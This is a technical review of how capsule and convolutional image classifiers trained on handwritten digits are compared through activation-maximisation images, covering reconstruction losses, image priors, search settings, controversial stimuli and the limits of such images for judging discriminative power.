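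Here $X$ contains the images and $Y$ their labels. $V$, $W$ and $Z$ are the weights of the encoder, classifier and decoder, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reconstruction. When $\lambda$ is zero, the encoder keeps the information that best predicts the labels. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoding shifts towards the principal components of the images, the directions in which they vary most. Digits vary mainly in the position of their strokes and very little in fine texture, so encoding texture would do little to improve reconstruction.

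The two-pixel example from the discussion of discriminative power shows how reconstruction can change an image. The image for the best classifier there was (0.78, −0.62). If the encoder can keep only one number and reconstruction dominates, its weights and its image become (0.76, 0.65). Both pixels are bright together, as they often are in the data, and this image is about twice as probable in class A as the first, but accuracy falls from 79.8% to 61.2%. If the encoder can keep two numbers, it has room for both reconstruction and classification, and accuracy stays at 79.8%.

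How far reconstruction and classification conflict depends on the data. Balestriero and LeCun found that for images without backgrounds, the best features for redrawing are also good for classifying, even when the encoder keeps relatively few numbers. Backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution all increase the conflict. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give MNIST as an example of a task with no distractors, meaning parts of the image unrelated to the class. The whole digit helps to identify the class, and the background is zero. A decoder trained on MNIST therefore mainly has to redraw the digit, whereas one trained on photographs must also redraw the sky behind a bird. On digits, reconstruction will probably make the images clearer without changing accuracy much.

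This account is plausible but not proven for capsules. Balestriero and LeCun extend the linear result to flexible non-linear encoders only at the start of training or when the decoder is linear, but the capsule decoder has three layers with non-linearities between them. Activation maximisation also starts from noise, far from the training digits, where neither part of the loss directly controls the slopes.

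The reconstruction loss keeps changing the weights after the network meets the margins. Yang and colleagues noticed that without a decoder, the margin loss on MNIST fell quickly even early in training. *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) describes a capsule network whose accuracy on MNIST levelled off before the quality of its reconstructed digits did, and suggests that reconstruction may not help classification much. The decoder can therefore keep changing the features and the activation-maximisation images after the network has little left to learn about classifying digits.

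Changes to training other than adding a decoder can also produce this effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, started from an existing image and changed its pixels to maximise a class score. With a standard convolutional network, this generally gives a grainy version of the original image. They found that it gives images resembling the class when the network is trained for randomised smoothing, a method that makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. These networks had neither capsules nor a reconstruction loss.

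### How capsule vectors spread over their dimensions

Punjabi and colleagues recognised that judging images by eye is limited, so they added a measurement they call energy compaction. They passed all the test images through each trained network, collected the capsule vectors, and used principal component analysis to find how much the vectors vary along each of their main directions. If the variance drops sharply after one or two components, the vectors differ in only a few ways. A gentle decline means the variation is spread over many dimensions. Punjabi and colleagues regard a gentle decline as the sign of an effective capsule, because capsules are supposed to use their dimensions to store properties such as slant and thickness.

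The decline was gentlest with both routing and strong reconstruction, and steepest with neither. A stronger reconstruction loss spread the variance more widely whether or not the network used routing, and removing reconstruction had the largest effect. Routing also increased the spread, but only slightly. Punjabi and colleagues concluded that reconstruction may matter more than routing for making capsules behave as intended. The results support this conclusion well as a claim about how much the vectors encode.

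Spreading capsule vectors more evenly across their dimensions does not necessarily make them separate the classes better, because a capsule network chooses the longest class capsule regardless of its direction. Two networks could differ only in the direction of their "6" capsule. In both, the capsule has a length of 0.95 for every six. In one network it always points the same way for sixes, so its dimensions have no variance. In the other it points in all directions equally often, which gives each of the 16 dimensions a variance of about 0.056. The two networks would still agree on the label of every image and have the same margin loss.

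Even where a classifier uses direction, the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that separate the classes. In the two-pixel data, the first principal component has 86% of the variance, mostly because of the shared lighting, and classifying by it alone is 61.2% accurate. Classifying by the second component, which has 14% of the variance, is 76.1% accurate. Balestriero and LeCun found the same pattern in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. A network trained on the components with 90% of the pixel variance reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on low-variance components with about 20% of the pixel variance reached 55%.

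The 2020 results themselves contain a counterexample to the idea that spread measures discriminative power. Among the networks without reconstruction, the one with routing has slightly more spread than the one without, but makes five more errors. Strong reconstruction considerably increases the spread in the networks without routing, but removes only one error.

The extra variation could reflect only differences in handwriting. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), a study of methods for learning representations without labels, notes that a reconstruction loss also rewards a network for encoding noise and irrelevant variation. A capsule that encodes the slant of a "6" on a separate dimension will score better on energy compaction without recognising sixes any better.

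Good reconstructions are also a poor guide to discriminative power. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of networks to reconstruct photographs from ten classes, training one network in each pair jointly with a classifier. The two networks could reach the same reconstruction error and produce equally good pictures, yet their classification accuracies could range from about 50% to almost 90%.

### Convolutional networks with a reconstruction network

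If reconstruction makes capsule images clearer, it might do the same for a convolutional network. Punjabi and colleagues suggested this comparison as future work but did not run it. Their closest test was the capsule network without reconstruction. Like the baseline, it has no decoder and produces images that are hard to read. Much of the capsule network's visual advantage therefore depends on the decoder.

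Gu and colleagues built the missing kind of network in 2021, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know which components make single capsule dimensions correspond to visible properties of a digit. Their networks share the capsule network's two convolutional layers and its decoder, and differ in what lies between them:

- **ConvNet-R** has a fully connected layer of 160 units, followed by an ordinary output layer of ten. The decoder redraws the digit from all 160 units.
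- **ConvNet-CR** divides the 160 units into ten groups of 16, one per class, and adds up each group to get the class score. The decoder receives only the group for the correct class, which makes the reconstruction class-conditional.
- **ConvNet-CR-SF** also applies the squash function, and uses the length of each group as the class score. Gu and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a capsule network without routing.

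The last of these is called a convolutional network, but its design matches the capsule network without routing that Punjabi and colleagues trained. That network made 33 errors with reconstruction and 34 without it.

Gu and colleagues measured how strongly each network concentrates one kind of change in a few units. They took a digit, made a series of copies that differed only in, say, rotation, and recorded the vector for the correct class each time. They then computed the variance of each unit over the series and divided it by the total, which gives shares $p_1, \dots, p_D$ that add up to one. The compactness score is the distance of these shares from an even distribution:

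$$C = \sum_{d=1}^{D} p_d \log (D\,p_d)$$

The score is zero if all units vary equally. With 16 units and natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 2.77 when only one unit varies. The averages on MNIST were:

| Change to the digit | ConvNet-R | ConvNet-CR | ConvNet-CR-SF | Capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.0003 | 0.0028 | 0.0325 | 0.0031 |
| Horizontal shift | 0.0016 | 0.0038 | 0.2010 | 0.0107 |
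| Vertical shift | 0.0009 | 0.0032 | 0.3192 | 0.0464 |
| Scale | 0.0004 | 0.0052 | 0.0146 | 0.0026 |
| Horizontal shear | 0.0003 | 0.0058 | 0.0476 | 0.0098 |
| Vertical shear | 0.0007 | 0.0022 | 0.0506 | 0.0021 |

Class-conditional reconstruction raises every score compared with ordinary reconstruction, and adding the squash function raises them all further. Adding dynamic routing to ConvNet-CR-SF gives the full capsule network and lowers every score by a factor of about 5 to 24. The masked decoder and the squash function therefore produce the features that might be credited to capsules as a whole, and routing weakens them. Routing is also unnecessary for good reconstruction. *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019) reports an even lower reconstruction error for capsule networks without it.

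All the scores are low in absolute terms, so even the most compact network spreads a simple vertical shift over many units. With 16 units, the highest score, 0.3192, roughly corresponds to one unit having a third of the variance and the others sharing the rest equally. The capsule network's best score, 0.0464, would correspond to one unit having about 15%, compared with 6% in an even split.

Gu and colleagues treat concentration as desirable, whereas Punjabi and colleagues prefer variance that is spread out. These preferences can be compatible, because the first concerns a single kind of change and the second concerns all the differences between test images. A capsule that represented each kind of change on its own dimension, such as rotation on one and thickness on another, would do well on both measurements. Neither measurement involves the error rate, so neither can establish discriminative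 power.

Gu and colleagues also changed one unit at a time and used the decoder to reconstruct the image. In the capsule network, changes of up to 0.2 in either direction visibly altered the digit. The convolutional networks needed a much wider range, up to 8 in either direction. Even over that range, changing a single unit had little effect on the image in ConvNet-R, a clear effect in ConvNet-CR, and a stronger one in ConvNet-CR-SF. Adding a decoder is therefore not enough to make individual units meaningful; it also matters that the decoder receives only the units for the correct class.

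All of these pictures come from the decoder. Gu and colleagues did not make activation-maximisation images, so their results do not show whether a search on ConvNet-CR would produce a clear "6" with a tail. ConvNet-CR does make the control easier to run, because it has the same decoder, kernel sizes and number of parameters as the capsule network.

### Single and overlapping digits

Gu and colleagues also tested how reconstruction affects accuracy. They used a capsule network without routing, whose primary capsules shared their transformation matrices. On single digits, it classified 99.29% correctly with class-conditional reconstruction, 99.39% without any reconstruction, and 99.43% with ordinary reconstruction, which uses all the capsules. The version without reconstruction made ten fewer errors per 10,000 images than the class-conditional version, but the spreads were 13 and 26 images,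 so the two are best treated as equal. On digits with slight rotations, shears and changes of size, accuracy was 93.55% with class-conditional reconstruction and 93.49% without any.

The outcome was quite different for images of overlapping digits, where a prediction counts as correct only if the network identifies both. Removing reconstruction from a capsule network with routing and separate matrices reduced its accuracy from 93.26% to 90.17%, or 309 more errors per 10,000 images. The spread was about 25 images, so removing reconstruction clearly reduced discriminative power on this task. Removing routing from the full network instead reduced accuracy to 90.07%. Sabour and colleagues had also found that routing helps with overlapping digits. With reconstruction in both cases, the error rate was 5.2% with three rounds of routing and 7.5% with one.

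Reconstruction seems to do more here than prevent overfitting. When Gu and colleagues removed it, accuracy on the training images also fell, from 94.03% to 90.28%. A probable reason is that the reconstruction loss provides information the class labels lack about which strokes belong to which digit. The decoder is trained to reproduce each original digit separately rather than the overlapping image. The original digits are available because the researchers made the images by combining them.

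Ordinary reconstruction worked almost as well as the class-conditional kind on this task, at 93.19%, but it gave much lower compactness scores in the convolutional networks. The form of reconstruction can therefore change how a network arranges its features with almost no effect on how well it classifies.

### Gradient-made changes in matched networks

A convolutional network with a decoder may still not produce images as clear as a capsule network's. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) trained a capsule network and two convolutional networks with decoders, one using class-conditional reconstruction and the other ordinary reconstruction. All three had the same number of parameters, with error rates on MNIST of 0.6%, 0.7% and 0.6%. The researchers then used gradients to make small changes to real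 images so that the networks would assign them to a different class. On photographs of house numbers, with "0" as the intended class, many of the changed inputs to the capsule network looked like zeros. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks.

This is the best evidence that something besides reconstruction contributes to clear capsule images. It is also further evidence against using such images to judge accuracy, because the capsule network had the highest error rate of the three on the house numbers, 10.7% compared with 9.3% and 9.5%. Frosst and colleagues found a similar contrast on pictures of clothing in 2018. Only the capsule network's changed images resembled the intended class, but its accuracy was 90.4%, while the convolutional networks reached 90.5% and 90.7%.

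Neither study is a substitute for the control that Punjabi and colleagues proposed. The search started from real images instead of noise and favoured changes that the decoder could redraw well, so the decoder directly helped shape the pictures. In the 2020 comparison, the decoder was not used in the search and could affect the images only through the weights it had helped train.

Qin and colleagues suggest that capsule networks use features closer to those that people use, but class-like changes are only indirect evidence of this. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. This kind of training is known to make gradients look more class-like. The researchers searched an image generator for pictures that two such classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, then asked people to label them.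 People labelled the pictures consistently, but the individual classifiers mostly agreed with those labels only at chance level.

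## What must be equal before two networks' images can be compared

Images from a capsule network and a convolutional network are hard to compare because the same search may suit one architecture better than the other, a problem the ablation mostly avoids. The 2019 survey of activation maximisation by Nguyen and colleagues describes comparisons between models as an open challenge for two reasons. An image prior may favour one network or dataset over another, and different architectures, especially ones of different depths, often need different search settings to produce their best images. Either problem can make similar features look different or different features look similar.

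### One image prior for two networks

The 3 × 3 median filter from the 2020 comparison can leave one network's image clean and another's noisy, even when both networks respond to the same strokes. Suppose the search adds a different grain to each image. In the first image, the grain has one bright pixel in every 2 × 2 block. At most four of the nine values around any pixel are then bright, so the filter turns all the grain dark. In the second image, the grain is a checkerboard. Each pixel has the same value as its four diagonal neighbours, which makes five out of nine, so the filter changes nothing.

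The filter can also hide a real difference. If only one of two networks responds to the flag at the top of a "1", and the search draws that flag one pixel wide, the filter erases it and both images show the same thick upright stroke.

A learned generator can also bias the comparison towards one network. The generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2016 learned to redraw photographs from the internal codes of one classifier, CaffeNet, so it may be better at drawing what CaffeNet responds to than what other networks respond to. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a test in which they trained a network on photographs with swapped colour channels. The generator had learned from ordinary photographs, but its images for that network had the swapped colours. A strong prior therefore doesn't always hide what a network has learned. But swapped colours affect the whole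 image, and a prior could still hide a detail as small as the tail of a "6".

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* explains how a prior mixes with the feature. A search that maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation and $R$ the penalty, finds the most probable image under

$$q(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)}$$

The penalty $R$ acts as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. If $R$ is total variation, it favours smooth images whatever the feature, so a smooth result may come from the feature, the penalty or both.

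Under this formula, equal penalties can also have unequal effects. If two networks have the same features but the second one's activations are ten times larger, the penalty is effectively ten times weaker for the second network, because maximising $10s - \lambda R$ gives the same image as maximising $s - (\lambda/10)R$. The second network's image will therefore be rougher, even though the features are the same.

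The paper's experiment indicates how much the method matters when the network stays the same. The researchers made images of 100 internal features of one vision model, DINOv3, using three methods adjusted to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Activation maximisation with a prior on the image's frequencies averaged 1.92, steering an image generator with text prompts averaged 1.95, and steering a diffusion model directly with the feature's activation averaged 2.92. Since the features were identical, the method alone accounts for the one-point difference between the lowest and highest averages. The study covers only one network, so it doesn't test whether a prior favours one network over another. The researchers also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss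 unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

### One set of search settings for two networks

Step size and the number of steps can have a similar effect. Suppose a pixel has a slope of 0.2 in one network and 0.02 in another, only because the second network's output is on a smaller scale. If the slopes stay constant and the step size is 0.05, a hundred steps take the pixel from black to white in the first network but only to a brightness of 0.1 in the second. Stopping both searches there would give a finished stroke in one image and mostly starting noise in the other.

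If the program clips pixels, as it did in 2020, running both searches for longer can create the opposite problem and hide a real difference between units. For example, suppose two units each compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The first gives the tail of a "6" as much weight as the loop, and the second gives the tail a hundredth of the loop's weight. After enough steps, every pixel with a positive weight is white in both images, so both show a complete "6".

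Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, had to choose settings for making images from several networks. Earlier researchers had mostly tuned their settings on one network, GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that these settings did not work well for other models, and that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. They concluded that any fixed settings would unfairly favour some models.

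One method adapts the search settings to each unit. Each search runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops when the slopes no longer shrink. It also includes a term that makes the images for a unit differ from each other. The program gives this term the largest weight at which the images still activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. The photographs thus provide a common reference for networks whose activations have different scales.

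The same approach would work for digits. Each search could run until the image activates the network's "6" output as strongly as the real six that activates it most. For a capsule, the comparison should use the length before the squash function, because the squashed length saturates.

### Unequal conditions in the 2020 comparison

Punjabi and colleagues used the same filter and clipping for both networks, but much else differed:

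| Condition | Capsule network | Convolutional network | Possible effect on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target unit | Length of a class capsule | Element of the class probability vector | Different saturation and competition between digits |
| Classification loss | Margin loss, which can reach zero | Cross-entropy, which cannot | Slopes of different sizes |
| Reconstruction | Strong | None | Clearer capsule images |
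| Kernels | 9 × 9 | 5 × 5 | Smoother slopes in the capsule network |
| Stride | 2 in one layer | 1 throughout | A grid pattern in the capsule images |
| Median filter | Every 100 steps | Every 100 steps | More noise removed from one network than the other |

Of these effects, only that of reconstruction has a test behind it, in the ablation. The others remain untested for the 2020 images.

The difference in targets may be smaller than the table suggests. The paper's main formula maximises a single activation, but a later passage implies that the search minimised the mismatch between the network's output and a vector with a 1 for the chosen digit and a 0 for the others. In that case, the capsule search would also have shortened the other nine capsules' output vectors, so digits would have competed in both networks.

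The effect of kernel size depends on the weights. A pixel in the middle of the image affects 81 positions in each grid of the capsule network's first layer, and 25 in the baseline's. Two neighbouring pixels share 72 of the 81 positions, but only 20 of the 25, so the slopes for neighbouring pixels may be more alike in the capsule network if the learned kernels are fairly smooth.

In the ablation, the capsule network without its decoder produced noisy images under otherwise identical conditions, so the conditions other than reconstruction are not enough to produce a clear "6". They could still have helped, and they make it hard to judge whether capsules add any clarity beyond what reconstruction does. Removing the decoder may also have changed the size of the slopes, in which case the same settings may not suit both versions equally well.

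The paper gives neither the step size nor the total number of steps. A simple check would be to repeat the searches with several step sizes, with and without the filter. If the capsule images were clearer every time, the settings would be unlikely to explain the difference.

### How strides and pooling put grids into the slopes

The possible grid pattern comes from how backpropagation passes gradients from a layer's output to its input. With a 9×9 kernel and a stride of 1, every input position away from the edges connects to the output through all 81 weights. With a stride of 2, each of these positions connects through only 25, 20 or 16 weights, because positions along each row or column alternate between five weights and four. Even if all the weights and incoming gradients are equal, some positions get a gradient more than one and a half times as large as others, in a pattern that repeats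 every two positions.

Max pooling also makes slopes uneven, because only the largest value in each neighbourhood affects the output. With 2 × 2 neighbourhoods, three out of four positions get a slope of zero. Both mechanisms can produce the checkerboards described in *Feature Visualization*.

The effect may be small in the capsule network. Its strided layer is the second one, so the slopes still pass back through the 9 × 9 kernels of the first. If all the weights are equal, this evens out most of the pattern, so slopes that alternate between 5 and 4 along a row become 41 and 40. Learned weights are not equal, so the grid could be stronger. But the median filter would remove the simplest version of the grid, turning a lattice with the values 25, 20 and 16 into 20 everywhere.

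Zhu and Cangelosi made small changes to photographs to raise a network's score for a wrong class. The changes formed a visible grid for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention, but were much less regular for ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the patches may cause the grid. This is plausible because the transformer multiplies every 16 × 16 patch by the same weights, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. However, the comparison is flawed because they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05 for the transformer and only 0.01 for ResNet50V2.

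### Class images from convolutional networks and a transformer

Zhu and Cangelosi also made class images for these two networks and two smaller convolutional ones, MobileNet and InceptionV3. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". MobileNet tended to repeat one motif across the image, InceptionV3 gave more coherent scenes, and ResNet50V2 gave sharply separated shapes. The transformer's images were more diffuse and abstract. The researchers attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image.

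The design can't separate this explanation from several others. The transformer has 86 million parameters and MobileNet 4.2 million, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that larger models tended to give more abstract images. They used 1,000 steps for every network but write that the search becomes harder as models grow, so a diffuse image may come from a search that needed more steps. They judged the images by eye and did not relate them to the networks' accuracy.

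### Differences that ordinary class images miss

Two units can also have the same best image but behave very differently. Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, illustrate this with two kinds of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes in a particular position, while a complex cell responds to the same stripes in any position. In a realistic model, the complex cell responds slightly more to one position than to the others, so activation maximisation produces a single striped patch in that position, just as it does for the simple cell. The image doesn't show that the complex cell would respond at least 80% as strongly to the stripes in any other position.

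To find such differences, Cadena and colleagues searched for a whole group of images at once, maximising

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \neq j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the unit's activation, and the second is an image prior, where $P$ is the probability of an image under a model of natural images. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the group, so raising it pushes all the images apart. For each unit, the researchers used the largest $\lambda$ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

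Cadena and colleagues applied this method to the early layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks with comparable accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-50 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. In one layer of VGG-19, the smallest distance could grow by a factor of two to a hundred before the activation fell below 90%. Many units in that layer responded to a texture wherever it lay. ResNet-50 had almost no such units, but its units tolerated small local distortions of a shape. Cadena and colleagues conclude that conventional activation maximisation would have missed this difference.

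Their finding about position is more reliable than their finding about overall variety. They measured variety by the distances between images in each network's own preceding layer, so a distance of 10 in VGG-19 need not mean the same as a distance of 10 in ResNet-50. To measure sensitivity to position, they made a large texture, cropped it at every possible position, and divided the unit's average response to these crops by its response to the best individual images. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the activations.

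The method would suit a test of the claim that capsules encode more of the variation among handwritten 1s. For each digit network, one could search for the most varied group of images that keeps the "1" output close to its maximum, and check whether bare, flagged and underlined strokes appear. The result would show what each network classifies as a "1", which is more relevant to classification than a single best image. It still wouldn't measure discriminative power, since a network could classify many kinds of "1" correctly and also classify some sevens as ones.

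### Human tests across nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues measured readability by testing people. Their nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) and differed in width, depth, training data and training method. For each model, they chose 84 units at random, mostly from intermediate layers. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activates it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. At least 63 people took part for each model and type of image, and the analysis used 76,000 responses.

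People scored about 80% for every model when the example images were photographs. The study covers synthetic images for only the seven convolutional models. The researchers left out the two transformers because the usual search gave incoherent images, and the one method that seemed to work added large-scale noise, which they considered hard to justify. None of the newer or larger models did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. With synthetic images, scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy on ImageNet rose.

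Comparing two versions of ResNet-50 is more informative about causes because they share an architecture. People did significantly better with synthetic images from the adversarially trained version than with those from the ordinary one. Changing the training therefore made the images easier to read, whereas the changes in architecture and scale did not.

These tests don't measure discriminative power. A unit scores high if people can predict when it responds, even if it does nothing to separate the classes. The nine models ranged in accuracy from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were not more readable, so readability would have been a poor way to pick the best classifier.

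### One concept in several networks

Another way to make a comparison fairer is to give the networks the same target. The "6" outputs of two classifiers have the same label, but intermediate units have no labels to match them by. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, solve this by training a shared list of concepts for several networks. They show the same photographs to each network and record its activations. An encoder for network $i$ turns its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a code $Z$, in which only a few entries are active for any image. Separate decoders $D^{(j)}$ then have to recover the activations of all the networks from that one code:

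$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \big\| A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)} \big\|, \qquad Z = \Psi^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder, and the program picks a different network $i$ at random for each training step. An entry of the code that helps recover every network's activations must stand for something they all represent, such as curves or the faces in a crowd.

In coordinated activation maximisation, the program picks one entry $k$ of the code and searches for a separate image for each network:

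$$x^{(i)}_* = \arg\max_x \big( Z^{(i)}_k(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

The images can then be compared as different networks' versions of the same concept. This makes the targets more comparable, but a shared prior and shared settings may still suit some networks better than others.

The method also gives little evidence about discriminative power, because a network can represent a concept without using it to separate classes. It may work poorly for the disputed tail of the "6" too. If only the capsule network represents the tail, an entry for it would help recover only that network's activations, so training would be less likely to include it.

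### The same image on both networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid comparing separate images. They search for a single image that two networks classify differently, then ask people what it shows. Suppose network A should see a "7" and network B a "3". The search maximises

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that network A assigns to a "7" being in the image. If A gives 0.95 for "7" and 0.02 for "3", and B gives 0.90 for "3" and 0.15 for "7", the score is 0.85. Because the score is the smallest of the four values, the search can't succeed by convincing only one network. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

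They also made the models' targets more similar. Each model had a separate yes-or-no output for every digit, and they rescaled these outputs on real digits to make the models' probabilities more comparable. The search still affects which images it produces, but both networks then classify the same pixels.

Their nine models for classifying digits included the 2017 capsule network, trained with its reconstruction network, and a small convolutional network based on VGG. They used the same trained capsule network in two ways. One took the class from the capsule lengths, as usual. The other used the decoder to reconstruct the image once for each of the ten digits, and favoured the digit whose reconstruction was closest to the input.

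Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of the disputed images and 100 real test digits. The table shows how well five of the models predicted these ratings, as an average correlation with individual people:

| Model | Error on MNIST | Match on disputed images | Match on real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.47% | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Capsule network, using lengths | 0.24% | 0.439 | 0.921 |
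| Capsule network, using reconstructions | 0.29% | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Adversarially trained network ($\ell_2$) | 1.07% | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Generative model with one network per digit | 1.00% | 0.671 | 0.779 |

The error rates of the capsule and convolutional networks differ by about as much as they did in 2020. But when the capsule network classified by length, it matched people's judgments of the disputed images barely better than the convolutional network did. This is evidence against the idea that capsules "demonstrate an understanding" of the digits, as Punjabi and colleagues put it, much more than convolutional features do.

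The images also differ from those of 2020. When Golan and colleagues set the capsule lengths against an ordinary classifier, the images had somewhat more structure than usual, but people mostly could not recognise a digit in them. When the reconstructions determined the class instead, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the digit assigned to the capsule network. The weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came only from the quantity being optimised. Training with a decoder therefore doesn't guarantee clear images when the search follows capsule lengths. The clean sixes of 2020 may also have depended on the median filter, or on the search having to satisfy only one network.

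Of the comparison methods described here, controversial stimuli are the most direct test of discriminative power, because they show which class each network assigns to an image. If people agree that an image is a "7" and a network labels it "3", the network has failed to separate the two digits on that image. Images that people can't recognise are less useful because they have no correct digit. They show that a network is overconfident, but not that it confuses one digit with another.

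The results also apply only to the data used. The search picks images because networks disagree about them, so a network's errors on these images do not predict its error rate on ordinary handwriting. The generative model in the table matched people best on the disputed images, yet it made about four times as many errors on MNIST as the capsule network. Golan and colleagues found the same pattern with small colour photographs when they compared two networks with the same architecture, one of which had also learned to model how common an image is and refined its input before classifying it. That network matched people better on the disputed photographs (0.351 against 0.162), but its error rate on ordinary ones was higher (9.7% against 6.2%).

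For the two networks of 2020, this method could test the claim that the convolutional network identifies a "6" only by its loop. One would search for images that the convolutional network labels "6" and the capsule network does not. If many of these images showed a low loop without a tail, they would support the claim much better than two separate grids of images can.

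## Whether the images show how a network treats real inputs

Matching the filters, targets and step sizes makes two networks' images easier to compare, but each image still shows only the input that excites a unit most. Discriminative power depends on how the unit responds to the digits it has to classify, which the image may not show, as with the simple and complex cells.

Suppose that two units both respond to the tail of a "6", and let $T$ be the tail's length, from 0 for no tail to 1 for a full one. The first unit's response is only 0.01 at $T = 0.5$ and then climbs to 1. The second unit's response is already 0.99 at $T = 0.5$ and then rises slightly to 1. Both respond most to a full tail, so a perfect search would return the same picture for both. If the rest of the network treats a response above 0.5 as a tail, the first unit detects only tails longer than about three quarters of the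 full length, while the second detects any tail longer than about a quarter.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an image explains how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a sanity check in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make activation-maximisation images for output units of GoogLeNet, which they chose because each output unit stands for a known class. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten images for each, and recorded the activations in every layer.

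They then measured how similar the activations for two inputs were, using the rank correlation, which is 1 if both inputs put a layer's activations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each layer they averaged three kinds of comparison: photographs of the same class with each other ($r_{\text{same}}$), photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and synthetic images with photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{syn}}$). The result for a layer is

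$$S = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the network processes a synthetic cat as it would another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means the synthetic cat is no closer to real cats than a photograph of a pizza is. For example, with correlations of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the score would be 0.1.

The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a mismatch in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, but the low scores continued into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. They concluded that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

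To test whether any unusual image would fail, they replaced the photographs in the two baselines with pictures from other collections, including one that contains no ImageNet classes. Pictures of the same class from these collections still had more similar activations than the synthetic images and photographs did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the failure, though the synthetic images may be much stranger than the pictures in those collections.

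The check probably makes the scores too low because it compares activations in the convolutional layers position by position, so a high score requires a shared layout as well as shared features. Photographs of airplanes often have an airplane in the middle and sky around it, while a synthetic image may repeat wings all over the frame. The rise in the last third also suggests that the synthetic images do contain features the network associates with the class, even if its earlier layers respond differently to them than to photographs. The experiment covers only one network and one way of making images.

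Even an image that passes the check would not show which of its features cause the response. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit ignores the cow. Likewise, a clear capsule image of a "6" might produce the same activations as a handwritten six without showing which strokes decide the label.

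### What the best image can predict

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a perfect search. Their theorem treats a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image, with every pixel between 0 and 1, into a response between 0 and 1. The search is assumed to find the images with the lowest and highest responses, and to report both responses:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

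A decoder $D$ is any rule, including a person's judgment, that uses these four items to predict the unit's response to other images. The simplest decoder does not use the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so its error is at most half the distance between them.

According to the theorem, no decoder can guarantee anything better if all we know is that the unit belongs to a neural network. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same $\Phi$ for which

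$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses pairs of functions much like the two tail detectors, one of which stays low until halfway while the other is high by then. A second theorem shows that a decoder cannot even guarantee to tell whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Further assumptions about the unit help surprisingly little:

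| What is known about the unit | Can one predict its response? | Can one tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, even a well-trained one | No | No |
| Its response only rises or only falls as the input grows | No | No |
| Its response is a convex function | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
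| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

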